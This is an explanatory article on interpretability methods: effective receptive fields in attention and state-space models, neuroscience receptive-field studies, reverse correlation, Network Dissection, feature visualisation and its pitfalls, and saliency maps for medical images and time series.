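MIT HAN Lab's *Why Stacking Sliding Windows Can't See Very Far* argues that the effective field is only about as long as the window, however many layers there are. One reason is that each token's contribution becomes diluted among the others in the window. The other is that skip connections preserve a position's own vector, leaving little room for information from elsewhere. *Stacking SWA Notes*, a summary of the argument, gives the influence of a token d positions back as

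(1 − α)^(d/W)

where α is the share of its own vector that a position keeps at each layer. If α is 0.95, influence falls to 5% at a distance of one window and to 1% at about one and a half windows.

This formula covers only one route through the layers, so it understates the effect of depth. If a token is two hops away, those hops can occur in any two of the 32 layers, which gives 496 combinations. If every layer keeps 95% of each vector and takes the other 5% from a plain average over the window, all the routes together put about a third of the weight on tokens more than one window back. The average distance is still only 0.8 windows, compared with the theoretical maximum of 32 windows.

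Both calculations describe an idealised model. A real attention head can put nearly all its weight on one token at the far end of its window, so the effective field has to be measured on the trained model. The guide *sliding window attention* recommends testing whether a model can retrieve facts from both inside and outside the window. Some models also include occasional full-attention layers, which connect distant tokens directly.

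State-space models and other recurrent models carry information forward in a running state. Their theoretical receptive field is all the preceding text, but each update can weaken what the state already holds. If the state keeps 99% of its contents at each token, 37% of a token's contribution remains after 100 tokens and only 0.004% after 1,000. In many recent models the share kept at each token depends on the text, so the effective field does too. Researchers also use gradients to measure the effective fields of image versions of these models. *Vision-TTT* (2026), for example, compares those of a ResNet, a transformer and the state-space model Vim.

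A larger theoretical field in one part of a model can reduce the whole model's use of distant text. *Short Window Attention Enables Long-Term Memorization* combined sliding-window attention with recurrent layers and found that larger windows made the model worse on long contexts. With a short window, the model could not rely on attention to retrieve distant information, so it learned to use its recurrent memory better. However, very small windows hurt performance even on short texts.

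### Heads with fixed positional kernels

Some attention heads weight tokens largely by distance. If the attention score is the sum of a content term and a distance term, the softmax turns the distance term into a fixed multiplier for each distance. These multipliers form the head's positional kernel.

If a head subtracts 0.5 from the attention score for every token of distance, and all tokens match equally well on content, tokens ten or more positions back get 0.7% of the attention in total. Under the same assumption, a head that subtracts only 1/256 per token still gives 2% to tokens at least 1,000 positions back.

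*Exploring Transformer Extrapolation* shows that such a penalty can make full attention behave like a sliding window, provided the sum of the multipliers over all distances is finite. For the penalty of 0.5, the sum is about 2.5, so text beyond a certain distance adds almost nothing. If the multiplier were instead 1 divided by the distance, the sum would grow without limit, and in a long enough text the distant tokens could together outweigh the nearby ones.

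Models can also learn positional kernels. In the first layer of GPT-2 Small, six of the twelve heads have similar, broad kernels and depend only weakly on content, so together they compute something close to a weighted average of the preceding text. One unit that takes this average as input activates on Commonwealth English. Words such as "colour" and "London" raise its activation, while "color" and "Texas" lower it. Calculating each word's contribution from the weights still requires a sample text, because the softmax divides each token's exponentiated score by a total that depends on the other tokens.

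## What does a unit respond to inside its receptive field?

Two units with the same receptive field can respond to different patterns inside it. Neuroscientists asked what single cells respond to long before anyone asked the same about units in artificial networks, and several methods for networks resemble the ones they used.

### Cells that prefer bars

*Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex* (1962) defines a cell's receptive field as the region of the retina, or of the visual field, where a stimulus can influence the cell's firing. Hubel and Wiesel recorded single cells in anaesthetised cats while projecting patterns of light onto a screen.

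When Hubel and Wiesel first showed round spots to an animal, the cells they recorded in its visual cortex did not fire. *The life of the cortical column* recounts that in 1958 a cell suddenly fired "like a machine gun" while they were sliding a black dot into their instrument. They found that cells in this area respond best to straight bars and edges at particular angles.

Hubel and Wiesel classified 233 of 303 cells as "simple". In the receptive fields of these cells, straight parallel lines separate regions where light increases firing from regions where it suppresses it. Many responded best to a narrow slit of light that just filled the central region. Turning the slit by more than 5 to 10 degrees usually weakened the response greatly or abolished it. A map of the regions, made with small spots of light, roughly predicted the response to other shapes, much as a linear unit's weights would.

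The other 70 cells were "complex", and their responses could not be predicted using spots. One did not respond to round spots of any size but responded to a horizontal slit almost anywhere in its field.

### Reverse correlation

Experimenters who pick patterns by hand can find only the preferences they think to test. Reverse correlation instead shows the unit random images, like the snow on an untuned television, and averages them, weighting each image by the unit's response. For a neuron, this means averaging the images that came shortly before each spike. Ringach and Shapley (2004), in *Reverse correlation in neurophysiology*, describe how Sutter did this in 1975 by letting each spike expose photographic film, so that the images added up on the film.

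For a linear unit, the average recovers the weights. Let the response be r = Σⱼ wⱼxⱼ, and let the images be white noise, in which every pixel varies independently around zero with variance σ². Then

E[r xᵢ] = Σⱼ wⱼ E[xⱼxᵢ] = σ² wᵢ

because the average of xⱼxᵢ is zero unless i and j are the same pixel.

The table shows this for two pixels that are each 1 or −1, so σ² is 1. The linear unit has weights of 2 and −1. The last column is for the earlier border detector, ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

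| Image | Linear unit | Same unit with a ReLU | Border detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, −1) | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| (−1, 1) | −3 | 0 | 2 |
| (−1, −1) | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average image, weighted by response | (2, −1) | (1, −0.5) | (0, 0) |

The ReLU halves the result but keeps its shape. Ringach and Shapley give a similar finding for neurons. If a cell filters its input linearly and then fires spikes at random at a rate set by the filter's output, the average is proportional to the filter. According to the textbook chapter *Neural Encoding II* (2000), the average, suitably scaled, is also the best linear estimate of the firing rate. But even the best linear estimate can be useless. For the border detector, the average is blank, although the unit responds strongly to half of the images.

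The images also have to be white noise. If the pixels are correlated, as in photographs, the average becomes Cov(x)w. This is Haufe and colleagues' pattern, apart from its scale, and it can highlight pixels whose weight is zero. Multiplying the average by the inverse of Cov(x) recovers the weights.

### Matching units to labelled concepts

Random noise may never activate a deep unit that responds to, say, dogs. Researchers therefore usually run the network on a large set of photographs and look at those that excite the unit most. Someone still has to work out what the photographs have in common. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated this step with a dataset in which people had labelled more than 1,000 concepts, including colours, textures, objects and parts of objects, mostly pixel by pixel. Their method works as follows:

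1. Find the activation level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across the dataset.
2. Enlarge the unit's activation map to the size of each image, and mark the pixels above that level.
3. For each concept, count the pixels that are both marked and labelled, and divide by the number that are marked, labelled or both.

Suppose a unit marks 1,000 pixels, lamps cover 1,500, and 500 pixels are in both groups. The overlap score for "lamp" is 500/2,000 = 0.25. Bau and colleagues call a unit a detector if its score exceeds 0.04. This threshold is low, since two regions of 1,000 pixels each exceed it if they share 77. But a high threshold would exclude common concepts, because a unit that marks 0.5% of all pixels can score at most 0.05 for a concept that covers 10% of them.

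To check the labels, the researchers showed people the image patches that most strongly activated units in an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. They counted only units for which people had agreed on a human-written description. In the last convolutional layer, people accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the human ones. In the first layer the figures were 37% and 82%, partly because the dataset had too few suitable labels for simple patterns.

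One test of whether single units are special replaced the 256 channels of the network's last convolutional layer with random mixtures of them. The mixing was a rotation that the next layer could undo, so no information was lost. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%, so in this network single units match human concepts far better than arbitrary mixtures do.

*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) reports that even in ResNet, which had the most detectors, only a small fraction of units passed the 0.04 threshold, and only about a quarter of the concepts matched any unit. It also argues that overlap doesn't show what a unit does. A unit may respond to lamps without the network using it to recognise them, and testing this requires removing the unit.

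### Feature visualisation

Instead of searching a dataset, feature visualisation creates an image that excites the unit. To generate an image for a class, Simonyan and colleagues maximised

S(I) − λ‖I‖²

where S is the class score, ‖I‖² is the sum of the squared pixel values, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. They started from an image of zeros and repeatedly changed the pixels in the direction of the gradient, with the network's weights fixed. Afterwards they added the average training image, which they had subtracted from the network's inputs.

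For a linear classifier, the best image is w/(2λ). With λ = 0.5, the image for the four-pixel dog classifier is (1.5, 1.3, 2.1, 0.0), which again equals its weights. Without the penalty, the pixel values would grow without limit.

In a deep network, this procedure tends to produce noisy patterns that excite the unit but mean nothing to people. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) describes some later remedies. One is to shift and rotate the image randomly during the optimisation, which favours larger shapes because patterns that depend on the exact position of every pixel no longer excite the unit. Another is to generate several images at once and reward differences between them, which can reveal that a unit responds to more than one thing. These remedies make the images easier to read, but some of what people see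 comes from the remedies rather than the unit.

### Photographs against synthetic images

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested whether synthetic images made by feature visualization help people predict a unit's behaviour. Ten participants saw reference images that excited a channel of Inception V1 very strongly or very weakly, then chose which of two new photographs would excite it more. They were right 82% of the time with synthetic reference images and 92% with photographs. Without reference images, they were close to the 50% expected from guessing.

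Participants also answered faster with photographs, by about 3.7 seconds when the answer was correct. In a second experiment with 23 people, experts did no better than others. When participants saw only one reference image, accuracy was 65% for a synthetic image and 73% for a photograph.

Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the task for 767 units in nine models, with more than 1,900 participants. The models ranged from GoogLeNet (another name for Inception V1), with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million, and their training sets ranged from 1 million to 400 million images. With photographs, people scored around 80% on every model. They scored lower with synthetic images on every model that was tested with both. Neither larger models nor more training data made units easier to interpret, and the newest designs were slightly less interpretable than GoogLeNet.

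The 80% accuracy was for an easy version of the task, in which the two new photographs came from the extreme ends of the unit's activation range. For two models, the researchers also tested less extreme photographs, with the more activating one at the 99th percentile. Accuracy dropped sharply when the references were photographs and fell nearly to chance when they were synthetic images. People could recognise what excites a unit most, but this helped them little with inputs that excite it slightly less.

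### Visualisations that show something else

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks whose visualisations have nothing to do with how they treat photographs. Suppose F is a unit that responds to feathers and D one that responds to doughnuts. The researchers added a detector E that outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic image. With a large constant k, the new unit computes

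A = ReLU(D − kE) + ReLU(F − k(1 − E))

If k is 100 and a photograph of a feather gives F = 9 and D = 2, the first term is zero and A is 9. During feature visualisation, E is 0, so A equals D and the optimisation produces an image of a doughnut. Applying this trick to the whole last layer of Inception V1 scrambled all its visualisations but lowered accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

Another version needed no detector. Synthetic images activate units far more strongly than photographs do, so this version added units that stay inactive until activation reaches the level synthetic images produce. All 512 units in one layer of ResNet-50 then had nearly identical visualisations, with no change in accuracy.

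These tricks matter mainly to an auditor who has to inspect someone else's model. Geirhos and colleagues tested an ordinary network, Inception V1, by comparing how each layer responded to the network's class visualisations and to real photographs. They scaled the similarity of the activations so that 1 means as alike as two photographs of the same class, and 0 means as alike as photographs of different classes. The similarity was close to 0 for roughly the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third.

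Low similarity in early layers may be harmless, since a drawing and a photograph of a cat also differ in texture. But the mismatch extended to middle layers, where units are supposed to respond to parts of objects. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that visualisations do not explain how the network processes photographs. A narrower interpretation is that a visualisation can show something a unit responds to without showing what in photographs usually activates it.

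Geirhos and colleagues also proved that if we know only a unit's highest and lowest activations and the inputs that produce them, we can predict little about its response to the inputs in between. For example, t and t¹⁰ both rise from 0 at t = 0 to 1 at t = 1. At t = 0.8, one is 0.8 and the other is about 0.11, so we can't even tell from the endpoints whether the activation is nearer its maximum or its minimum. The same problem applies to neural networks in general. They recommend using visualisations to form hypotheses, not to confirm them, and always looking at real examples too.

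### Reading text units from their top examples

Real examples can also mislead, because the pattern they suggest can depend on the dataset. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the sentences that most strongly activated single neurons in BERT's final layer. For neuron 221, the top sentences from a set of Quora questions were about the meaning of songs. Those from a set of Wikipedia passages described events and began with a date, and those from a collection of novels described people taking objects out of pockets and briefcases.

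Each dataset alone suggested a clear but different meaning. To see how common this is, two annotators looked for patterns in groups of ten sentences, without knowing whether the sentences were top examples or random ones:

| Source of the ten sentences | Groups in which both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|
| Top examples for a neuron | 80% |
| Top examples for a random direction | 82% |
| Random sentences | 14% |

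The top examples for a random direction, meaning an arbitrary mixture of neurons, looked just as meaningful as those for a single neuron. Annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four datasets.

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion mainly to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences lie close together, so the ten farthest in any direction are likely to be neighbours with something in common. Each dataset also occupies its own region, so the farthest sentences differ from one dataset to the next. The researchers recommend testing any interpretation on several datasets.

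This seems to conflict with *Network Dissection*, where random mixtures matched far fewer concepts. But *Network Dissection* measured overlap across a whole dataset, while the annotators in the other study saw only ten sentences. The units also differ. BERT's final-layer neurons are entries in the running vector, and no ReLU is applied to each one separately, so training is less likely to align them with concepts.

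### Automatic descriptions

A model may have thousands of units, too many to describe by hand. Researchers now often give a language model the inputs that activate a unit most and ask what they have in common. Many describe features from a sparse autoencoder instead of single units, because one unit often responds to several unrelated things.

In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) compared this approach with one that needs no examples. They used Gemma 3 and InternVL3, which each connect an image network to a language model. They gave each model a blank white image, steered it by adding one feature's direction to the image network's activations, and asked it what it saw. A third method combined steering with the top five images.

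The test of a description was whether an image generator's drawing of it activated the feature more than a random photograph did. The table shows the fraction of times it did, with chance at 0.5. For the methods that use top images, a heatmap showed where the feature was active.

| Method | Gemma 3 | InternVL3 |
|---|---|---|
| Steering a blank image | 0.675 | 0.655 |
| Top five images | 0.791 | 0.775 |
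| Both | 0.838 | 0.833 |

Steering alone did worst, but it avoided the error of describing things that just happened to be in the photographs. For one feature, the top images led to the description "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms", while steering led to a description of dense branches with berries. Among the 300 Gemma features for which the two methods' scores on another test differed most, the top-image method described 125 background features as animals. Hiding the inactive parts of the images reduced this to 23, but it also lowered the score in the table from 0.791 to 0.723. Since the researchers chose these 300 features because the methods' scores differed, the counts don't show how common the error is overall.

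The methods also answer different questions. Top images show what activates a feature, whereas steering shows what the language model makes of it.

Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, described image patches using labels that already existed for the features of a language model's text autoencoder. They trained the layer that passes image patches to the language model so that the autoencoder could reconstruct the patches well. For one model, this roughly tripled how often at least one of the three most active labels matched something in the image. Another language model judged the matches, and one correct label in three is a lenient standard.

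The patch that most activated a label such as "cat" lay inside a box around the object 93% of the time in the image network DINOv2, but only 20% of the time in CLIP. Attention mixes information between patches, so a background patch can carry information about a cat elsewhere in the image.

Kravets and colleagues tested the labels by changing them. After they added the "dog" direction to the patches showing a cat, the model generated a description of a dog on the couch. On a scale from 0 to 2, such replacements scored 1.46 with DINOv2, compared with 0.06 without the special training. The labels therefore affect this model's output, but they describe a model trained to fit them. The training also slightly lowered the smallest model's performance.

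### Images that drive real neurons

In 2019, two teams applied feature visualisation to biological neurons: Walker and colleagues in the visual cortex of mice, and Bashivan and colleagues in that of macaque monkeys. Both teams recorded neurons' responses to many images and used a neural network to predict those responses. They then optimised new images to excite the model's version of a neuron, and showed these images to the animals.

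The images drove the real neurons strongly. In the mouse experiments, they produced stronger responses than control images did, and many looked more complex than the striped patches that neuroscientists had long considered ideal for activating neurons in this part of the brain.

An image optimised on a model of a neuron could exploit a quirk of the model, in which case the real neuron would not respond to it. The recordings test for this, which isn't possible with artificial networks. A strong response rules out a quirk, but it doesn't show how the neuron responds to ordinary scenes, because the optimised image is an extreme stimulus.

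## Do these methods work on medical images?

Saliency methods run on medical images without code changes, because an X-ray or a retinal photograph is also a grid of pixel values. But accurate maps are harder to produce for medical images. The evidence for a disease may be a tiny nodule, or a haziness across both lungs with no clear edge. Some scans are three-dimensional, so the map has to highlight the right slice as well as the right place within it.

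Labels that outline disease are also scarce because radiologists take a long time to draw them by hand. Developers therefore often train a classifier on whole-image labels and use its saliency maps to show where the disease is. Saliency methods were not designed to locate disease, and a doctor may act on the maps.

Saliency maps can fail badly on three-dimensional scans. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist judged 150 Grad-CAM maps of a 3D convolutional network. Only 37 highlighted a slice that contained the lesion, and none highlighted the lesion's core.

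### Comparing maps with radiologists' outlines

*Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) tested eight methods on two sets of chest X-rays, one with outlines of collapsed lungs and the other with boxes around signs of pneumonia. The score measures how well a pixel's saliency predicts whether the pixel lies inside the marked area. A perfect map scores 1, and a random map scores about the fraction of the image that the marked area covers.

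| | Collapsed lung | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst saliency method (smoothed Integrated Gradients) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average of all training and validation outlines | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Best saliency method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

The average outline is the same picture for every patient and contains no information about the classifier. Yet only XRAI, which builds on Integrated Gradients by scoring whole regions, did significantly better than this outline. If doctors need to know where the disease is, Arun and colleagues recommend training a network to locate it.

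XRAI failed the weight randomisation test on both sets, while Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM passed. The two guided methods had failed when Adebayo and colleagues tested them on photographs, also with Inception v3. The pass criterion may explain the difference. A method passed if randomising the weights changed its map more than switching to another patient's X-ray did. Chest X-rays look much alike, so a method that mostly traces edges could pass this test easily.

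Arun and colleagues also trained the same network twice and compared the maps. For collapsed lungs, the structural similarity of the two maps ranged from 0.176 for SmoothGrad to 0.643 for XRAI. Two networks trained on the outlines reached 0.976. With low similarity, a doctor could see a very different map after a routine retraining, even if the diagnosis stayed the same. The difference isn't necessarily an error, since two classifiers can rely on different evidence.

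Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, added a human comparison. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding, and a separate group of radiologists then outlined the same findings. The researchers compared both the second group's outlines and the saliency maps with the first group's. They used two measures:

- Overlap is the shared area divided by the combined area, as in *Network Dissection*.
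- The hit rate is how often the map's brightest point, or the point a radiologist chose, falls inside the reference outline.

Grad-CAM did best of the seven methods, but on average its overlap was 27% lower than the radiologists' and its hit rate 29% lower. The gap was largest for lung lesions, where its overlap was 76% lower. The maps did worse on findings that were small, elongated or irregular. Saporta and colleagues suspect this is because the maps are coarse. Grad-CAM's 14 by 14 grid, enlarged to an X-ray 2,000 pixels wide, has cells about 143 pixels across, so a nodule 50 pixels across would fill about an eighth of one cell.

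For two findings, Grad-CAM's maps overlapped with the reference outlines more than the second group of radiologists' outlines did. One was consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills part of the lung. Radiologists often disagree about where a finding ends, and their highest average overlap, for enlarged hearts, was only 0.72.

### Why an outline can't test faithfulness

An expert's outline shows where the disease is, whereas a saliency map is supposed to show what the classifier used, so overlap between the two measures plausibility. Saporta and colleagues point out that overlap may be poor because the classifier relied on something other than the disease and the map correctly shows this, or because the classifier relied on the disease and the map is wrong. It is also possible that the classifier relied on something else and the map is wrong too.

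Arun and colleagues give the example of a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. If a classifier recognises the tube, a faithful map will highlight it and score badly, because most of the tube may lie outside the outline. A map that always highlighted the usual site of the disease would score better, as the average outline did.

These causes are hard to tell apart in the results for tubes and other support devices. Saporta and colleagues' classifier recognised the devices very well, with a score of 0.969 where 0.5 is chance, but Grad-CAM's brightest point fell on them only 36% of the time. Grad-CAM's grid may have been too coarse for thin tubes, or the classifier may have learned what very ill patients look like.

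Saliency maps that agree with medical criteria on one dataset may not do so on another. In *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*, maps of glaucoma classifiers tended to highlight the upper and lower parts of the optic disc, as medical criteria would suggest, but only for glaucoma images from the researchers' own dataset. On images from other sources the agreement disappeared, even where accuracy fell only slightly.

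### Deletion tests on breast MRI

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) uses deletion and insertion tests to measure the faithfulness of seven saliency methods. The classifier is a transformer that processes an MRI scan of a single breast one slice at a time, combines the slices and predicts no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. It was trained on 792 scans, and the saliency methods were tested on another 116.

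They removed patches in four ways. The scans' values were standardised, so most lay near zero. "Black" patches had a value of −10 and "white" ones a value of 10, both outside the range of any test scan. The third option was the lowest value in the scan itself. The fourth, attention masking, excludes the patches from the transformer's attention, so they play no part in the computation. These are some of the deletion scores, where lower is better:

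| Order of removal | Black | White | Scan's lowest value | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |

With black patches, no method did much better than random removal, and HiResCAM did slightly worse. This is probably because such extreme values disrupt the classifier wherever they appear. With attention masking, HiResCAM was clearly better than random removal. The top two methods changed order from column to column, but the differences between them were within the margin of error.

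*Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* covers brain tumour scans and chest X-rays. There too, random maps sometimes beat established methods in a version of the insertion test.

The choice of target class made a larger difference. A deletion test that tracks one class's probability favours Grad-CAM over attention rollout, whose maps don't depend on the class. For a fairer comparison, Poolpol and colleagues averaged each gradient-based method's maps over the three classes. Under attention masking, this worsened Grad-CAM's score from 0.336 to 0.475, close to random. Attention rollout scored 0.413, much worse than Grad-CAM's original score but clearly better than its averaged one. The averaging, which used absolute gradients, may itself have harmed Grad-CAM's maps, and the researchers don't claim it is the best way to compare the methods.

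Patch size can also affect such tests, as can the choice between tracking the predicted class and the correct one. The study mentions both but doesn't report how the results change with either.

For transformers, Poolpol and colleagues recommend removing patches by attention masking, comparing class-specific methods only with one another, and measuring faithfulness before interpreting a map clinically. In their example of a malignant tumour, every class-specific method highlighted the lesion, although the methods' average scores differed widely. The classifier was right for only 57% of the test scans. The tests are still valid, because a map should be faithful even to a weak model, but the ranking could differ for a stronger one.

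### Shortcuts in COVID-19 classifiers

Saliency maps have been more useful for finding out why a medical classifier fails. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks the same way as several teams that had reported high accuracy at detecting COVID-19. One of their datasets combined 408 X-rays of COVID-19 patients, collected from scientific publications and websites, with 112,120 X-rays of other patients from one American hospital. Any consistent difference between the two sources therefore predicted the label.

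DeGrave and colleagues found that the networks scored about 0.99 on new X-rays from the same sources, but only 0.70 to 0.76 on X-rays from other hospitals (0.5 is chance). The saliency maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the edges of the image, the shoulders, and the letters that mark the patient's left or right side.

The researchers then edited the X-rays to check. Swapping the side markers between a positive and a negative X-ray changed the network's output far more than swapping random patches of the same size. For one positive X-ray, the predicted log-odds of COVID-19 fell from 10.0 to 4.4. The network still gave a probability of about 99%, so the marker alone did not decide the diagnosis. Moving the shoulders to the top of a negative X-ray raised the predicted odds of COVID-19.

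The poor results at other hospitals had already revealed a problem, and the saliency maps helped locate it. But testing at other hospitals won't expose a shortcut that also works there. DeGrave and colleagues found that patients' positioning differed between positive and negative X-rays in similar ways in both of their datasets, so a network could rely on positioning and still do well in an outside test.

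The choice of method affects which shortcuts are visible. In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, Grad-CAM mostly highlighted the lower lungs and the edges of the heart. Finer gradient maps of the same network also highlighted wires, tubes and written annotations. As with the planted hospital tags, these highlights need to be checked by editing the image.

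### Doctors reading with and without maps

In *Using a Deep Learning Algorithm and Integrated Gradients Explanation to Assist Grading* (Sayres, Taly and colleagues, 2019), ten ophthalmologists graded 1,796 retinal photographs for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes. They worked without help, with a model's predicted grades, or with the grades and a heatmap. Sensitivity is the share of patients with at least moderate disease whom the doctors identified, and specificity is the share of other patients whom they correctly cleared.

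| Help given | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.4% | 96.6% |
| Predicted grades | 87.5% | 96.1% |
| Predicted grades and heatmap | 88.7% | 95.5% |

Almost all of the improvement came from the grades. On the full five-grade scale, grades with heatmaps made doctors more accurate for patients with the disease but less accurate for patients without it. Even a healthy eye's heatmap has a brightest spot, which may have led doctors to see disease there.

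Heatmaps may still help in particular cases. *Using a deep learning algorithm and integrated gradient explanation to assist grading* (Taly, Joseph and colleagues, 2019), another abstract of the study, reports results for nine readers. Heatmaps gave an extra benefit when the photograph was poor, when the model was uncertain about a diseased eye, and when advanced disease had signs that doctors often missed, such as scars from laser treatment.

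Later research hasn't settled the question. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Saliency maps and similar methods often improved clinicians' opinion of the AI system, but their effect on decisions was less clear. Explanations based on similar cases or medical concepts had better results in several studies.

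Some of the most favourable results come from weakly designed studies. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists' accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9% when they used Grad-CAM maps. But they always read each scan without the map first, so part of the gain may come from seeing the scan a second time.

A model's feedback can also fail to help when the model is wrong. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, showed 94 radiographers and students X-rays of arms and hands, then a heatmap, then the model's diagnosis. The model was right about only 12 of the 21 examinations. Its feedback improved accuracy overall, but not when the model was wrong or when students looked at X-rays showing an injury or disease. Participants' trust in the model fell during the study.

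The form of the explanation and the reader's experience may both matter. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) describes a study by Prinster and colleagues in which radiologists did better with explanations that pointed to features of the image than with those that compared it to typical examples. It also describes a study by Gaube and colleagues in which less experienced clinicians benefited most and experts did not benefit significantly.

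Clinicians often find the maps too vague. In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), seven radiologists assessed maps from a model that diagnoses a muscle disease and complained that the highlights were broad and in the wrong places. Five fully distrusted the model and the other two tended to distrust it. In the study for *Co-Annotator* (2026), trainee eye doctors wanted two or three marked points, each with a reason and a confidence score, instead of a full heatmap. Using the system did not change their accuracy.

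More specific explanations have had some success. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists diagnosed moles and melanomas. Detailed explanations in dermatological terms raised their balanced accuracy by 2.8 percentage points compared with an AI system that gave none. *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy* used a version of BagNet to detect diabetic retinopathy. The model showed ophthalmologists up to 12 boxes around the patches that contributed most to the prediction, each the size of the network's effective receptive field. Only six ophthalmologists took part, three of whom co-wrote the paper.

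## Do these methods work on time series, sound, genomes and weather data?

Vital signs, recordings, DNA and weather data can all be written as lists of numbers, so saliency methods run on them as they do on photographs and medical scans. Whether the resulting maps are useful depends on four conditions:

- People can read the input. Anyone can see that a highlighted patch covers a dog's ear, but nobody can interpret a single reading from a microphone.
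- Some baseline stands for the absence of information. Sarpong and Commey suggest fitting it to the type of input, such as a paraphrase for a sentence.
- The important information sits in identifiable places, as an ear does in a photograph.
- There is a way to check the map that doesn't depend on the model or on what looks sensible.

Explanations of models trained on genomes or weather data are harder to read than explanations of models trained on photographs, but they are easier to check, because biologists can change a letter of DNA in a living cell and meteorologists can compare a saliency map with the equations of physics.

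### Time series

A multivariate time series records several quantities at once, such as a patient's heart rate, blood pressure and temperature every minute. A saliency map has to highlight both the right minute and the right quantity. In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) tested this on artificial series with 50 quantities and 50 time steps. They filled each series with random values, then added 1 to certain cells for one class and subtracted 1 for the other, so they knew which cells carried information about the class. They applied ten saliency methods to recurrent networks, convolutional networks and transformers that classified the series with more than 95% accuracy.

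The saliency methods usually found the right time steps but not the right features within them. If some features mattered at a time step, the maps tended to highlight almost all 50 of them. The type of network affected the maps more than the choice of method did. For LSTMs, removing the highest-scoring cells reduced accuracy about as much as removing random cells.

The maps were accurate when an image network processed the same series as pictures, and when Ismail and colleagues rearranged each series into a single feature. They conclude that the methods fail when time and features are separate dimensions of the input, but they don't establish the mathematical reason. They don't recommend turning every time series into a picture, because doing so may make the model less accurate.

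Instead, they propose a repair that works with any saliency method:

1. Set all features at one time step to zero, recompute the map and add up how much it changes. This gives the step's time score.
2. At each step whose time score is above a threshold, set one feature at a time to zero and again add up the changes. This gives each feature's score.
3. Multiply the two scores.

Suppose the time score at 3 a.m. is 6, and the feature scores are 5 for heart rate and 0.5 for temperature. Multiplying the time score by each feature score gives final scores of 30 for heart rate and 3 for temperature, even if the original map showed both equally bright.

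The table shows results for a convolutional network. The informative cells formed a box that either stayed in the middle of the series or changed position from one series to the next. The match score combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect. The accuracy columns give the model's average accuracy as the highest-scoring cells are removed, so lower is better.

| Method | Match, fixed box | Match, moving box | Accuracy, fixed box | Accuracy, moving box |
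|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.331 | 0.225 | 64.9% | 95.4% |
| SmoothGrad | 0.294 | 0.241 | 64.0% | 92.9% |
| DeepSHAP | 0.344 | 0.288 | 68.3% | 94.1% |
| Gradient with the repair | 0.399 | 0.335 | 62.2% | 84.0% |

The repair helped on every measure, but the match is still far from perfect. The repair is also slow, because it needs 300 extra maps if five of the 50 time steps pass the threshold.

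Measuring how much accuracy fell when cells were removed was a poor substitute for checking the maps against the known location of the information. The methods whose top cells reduced accuracy fastest when removed usually had the lowest precision and recall. Unfamiliar inputs can't explain this, because the researchers replaced the removed cells with new values from the same random process. Checking against the known location is imperfect too, because a model may need only part of the box that holds the information, and a faithful map could then leave out the rest.

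The repair also uses zero as its baseline, which is a neutral value halfway between the two classes in these artificial series. In a hospital record, a blood pressure of zero would be an emergency, so the baseline has to be something like the patient's usual reading. Real sensors can also record disturbances that a model subtracts from other signals, so a channel can have a large weight without containing the signal, as in the brain recordings.

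### Sound

A recording is a list of air-pressure readings, often 44,100 per second. A saliency map of these readings can show when something important happened, but not whether it was a high note or a low rumble. Most researchers therefore use a spectrogram, a picture with time along one axis and frequency along the other. This is easier to read, but sounds overlap in a way that solid objects don't, so a single cell can contain part of a dog's bark and part of a car engine's noise. Highlighting that cell doesn't show which sound mattered.

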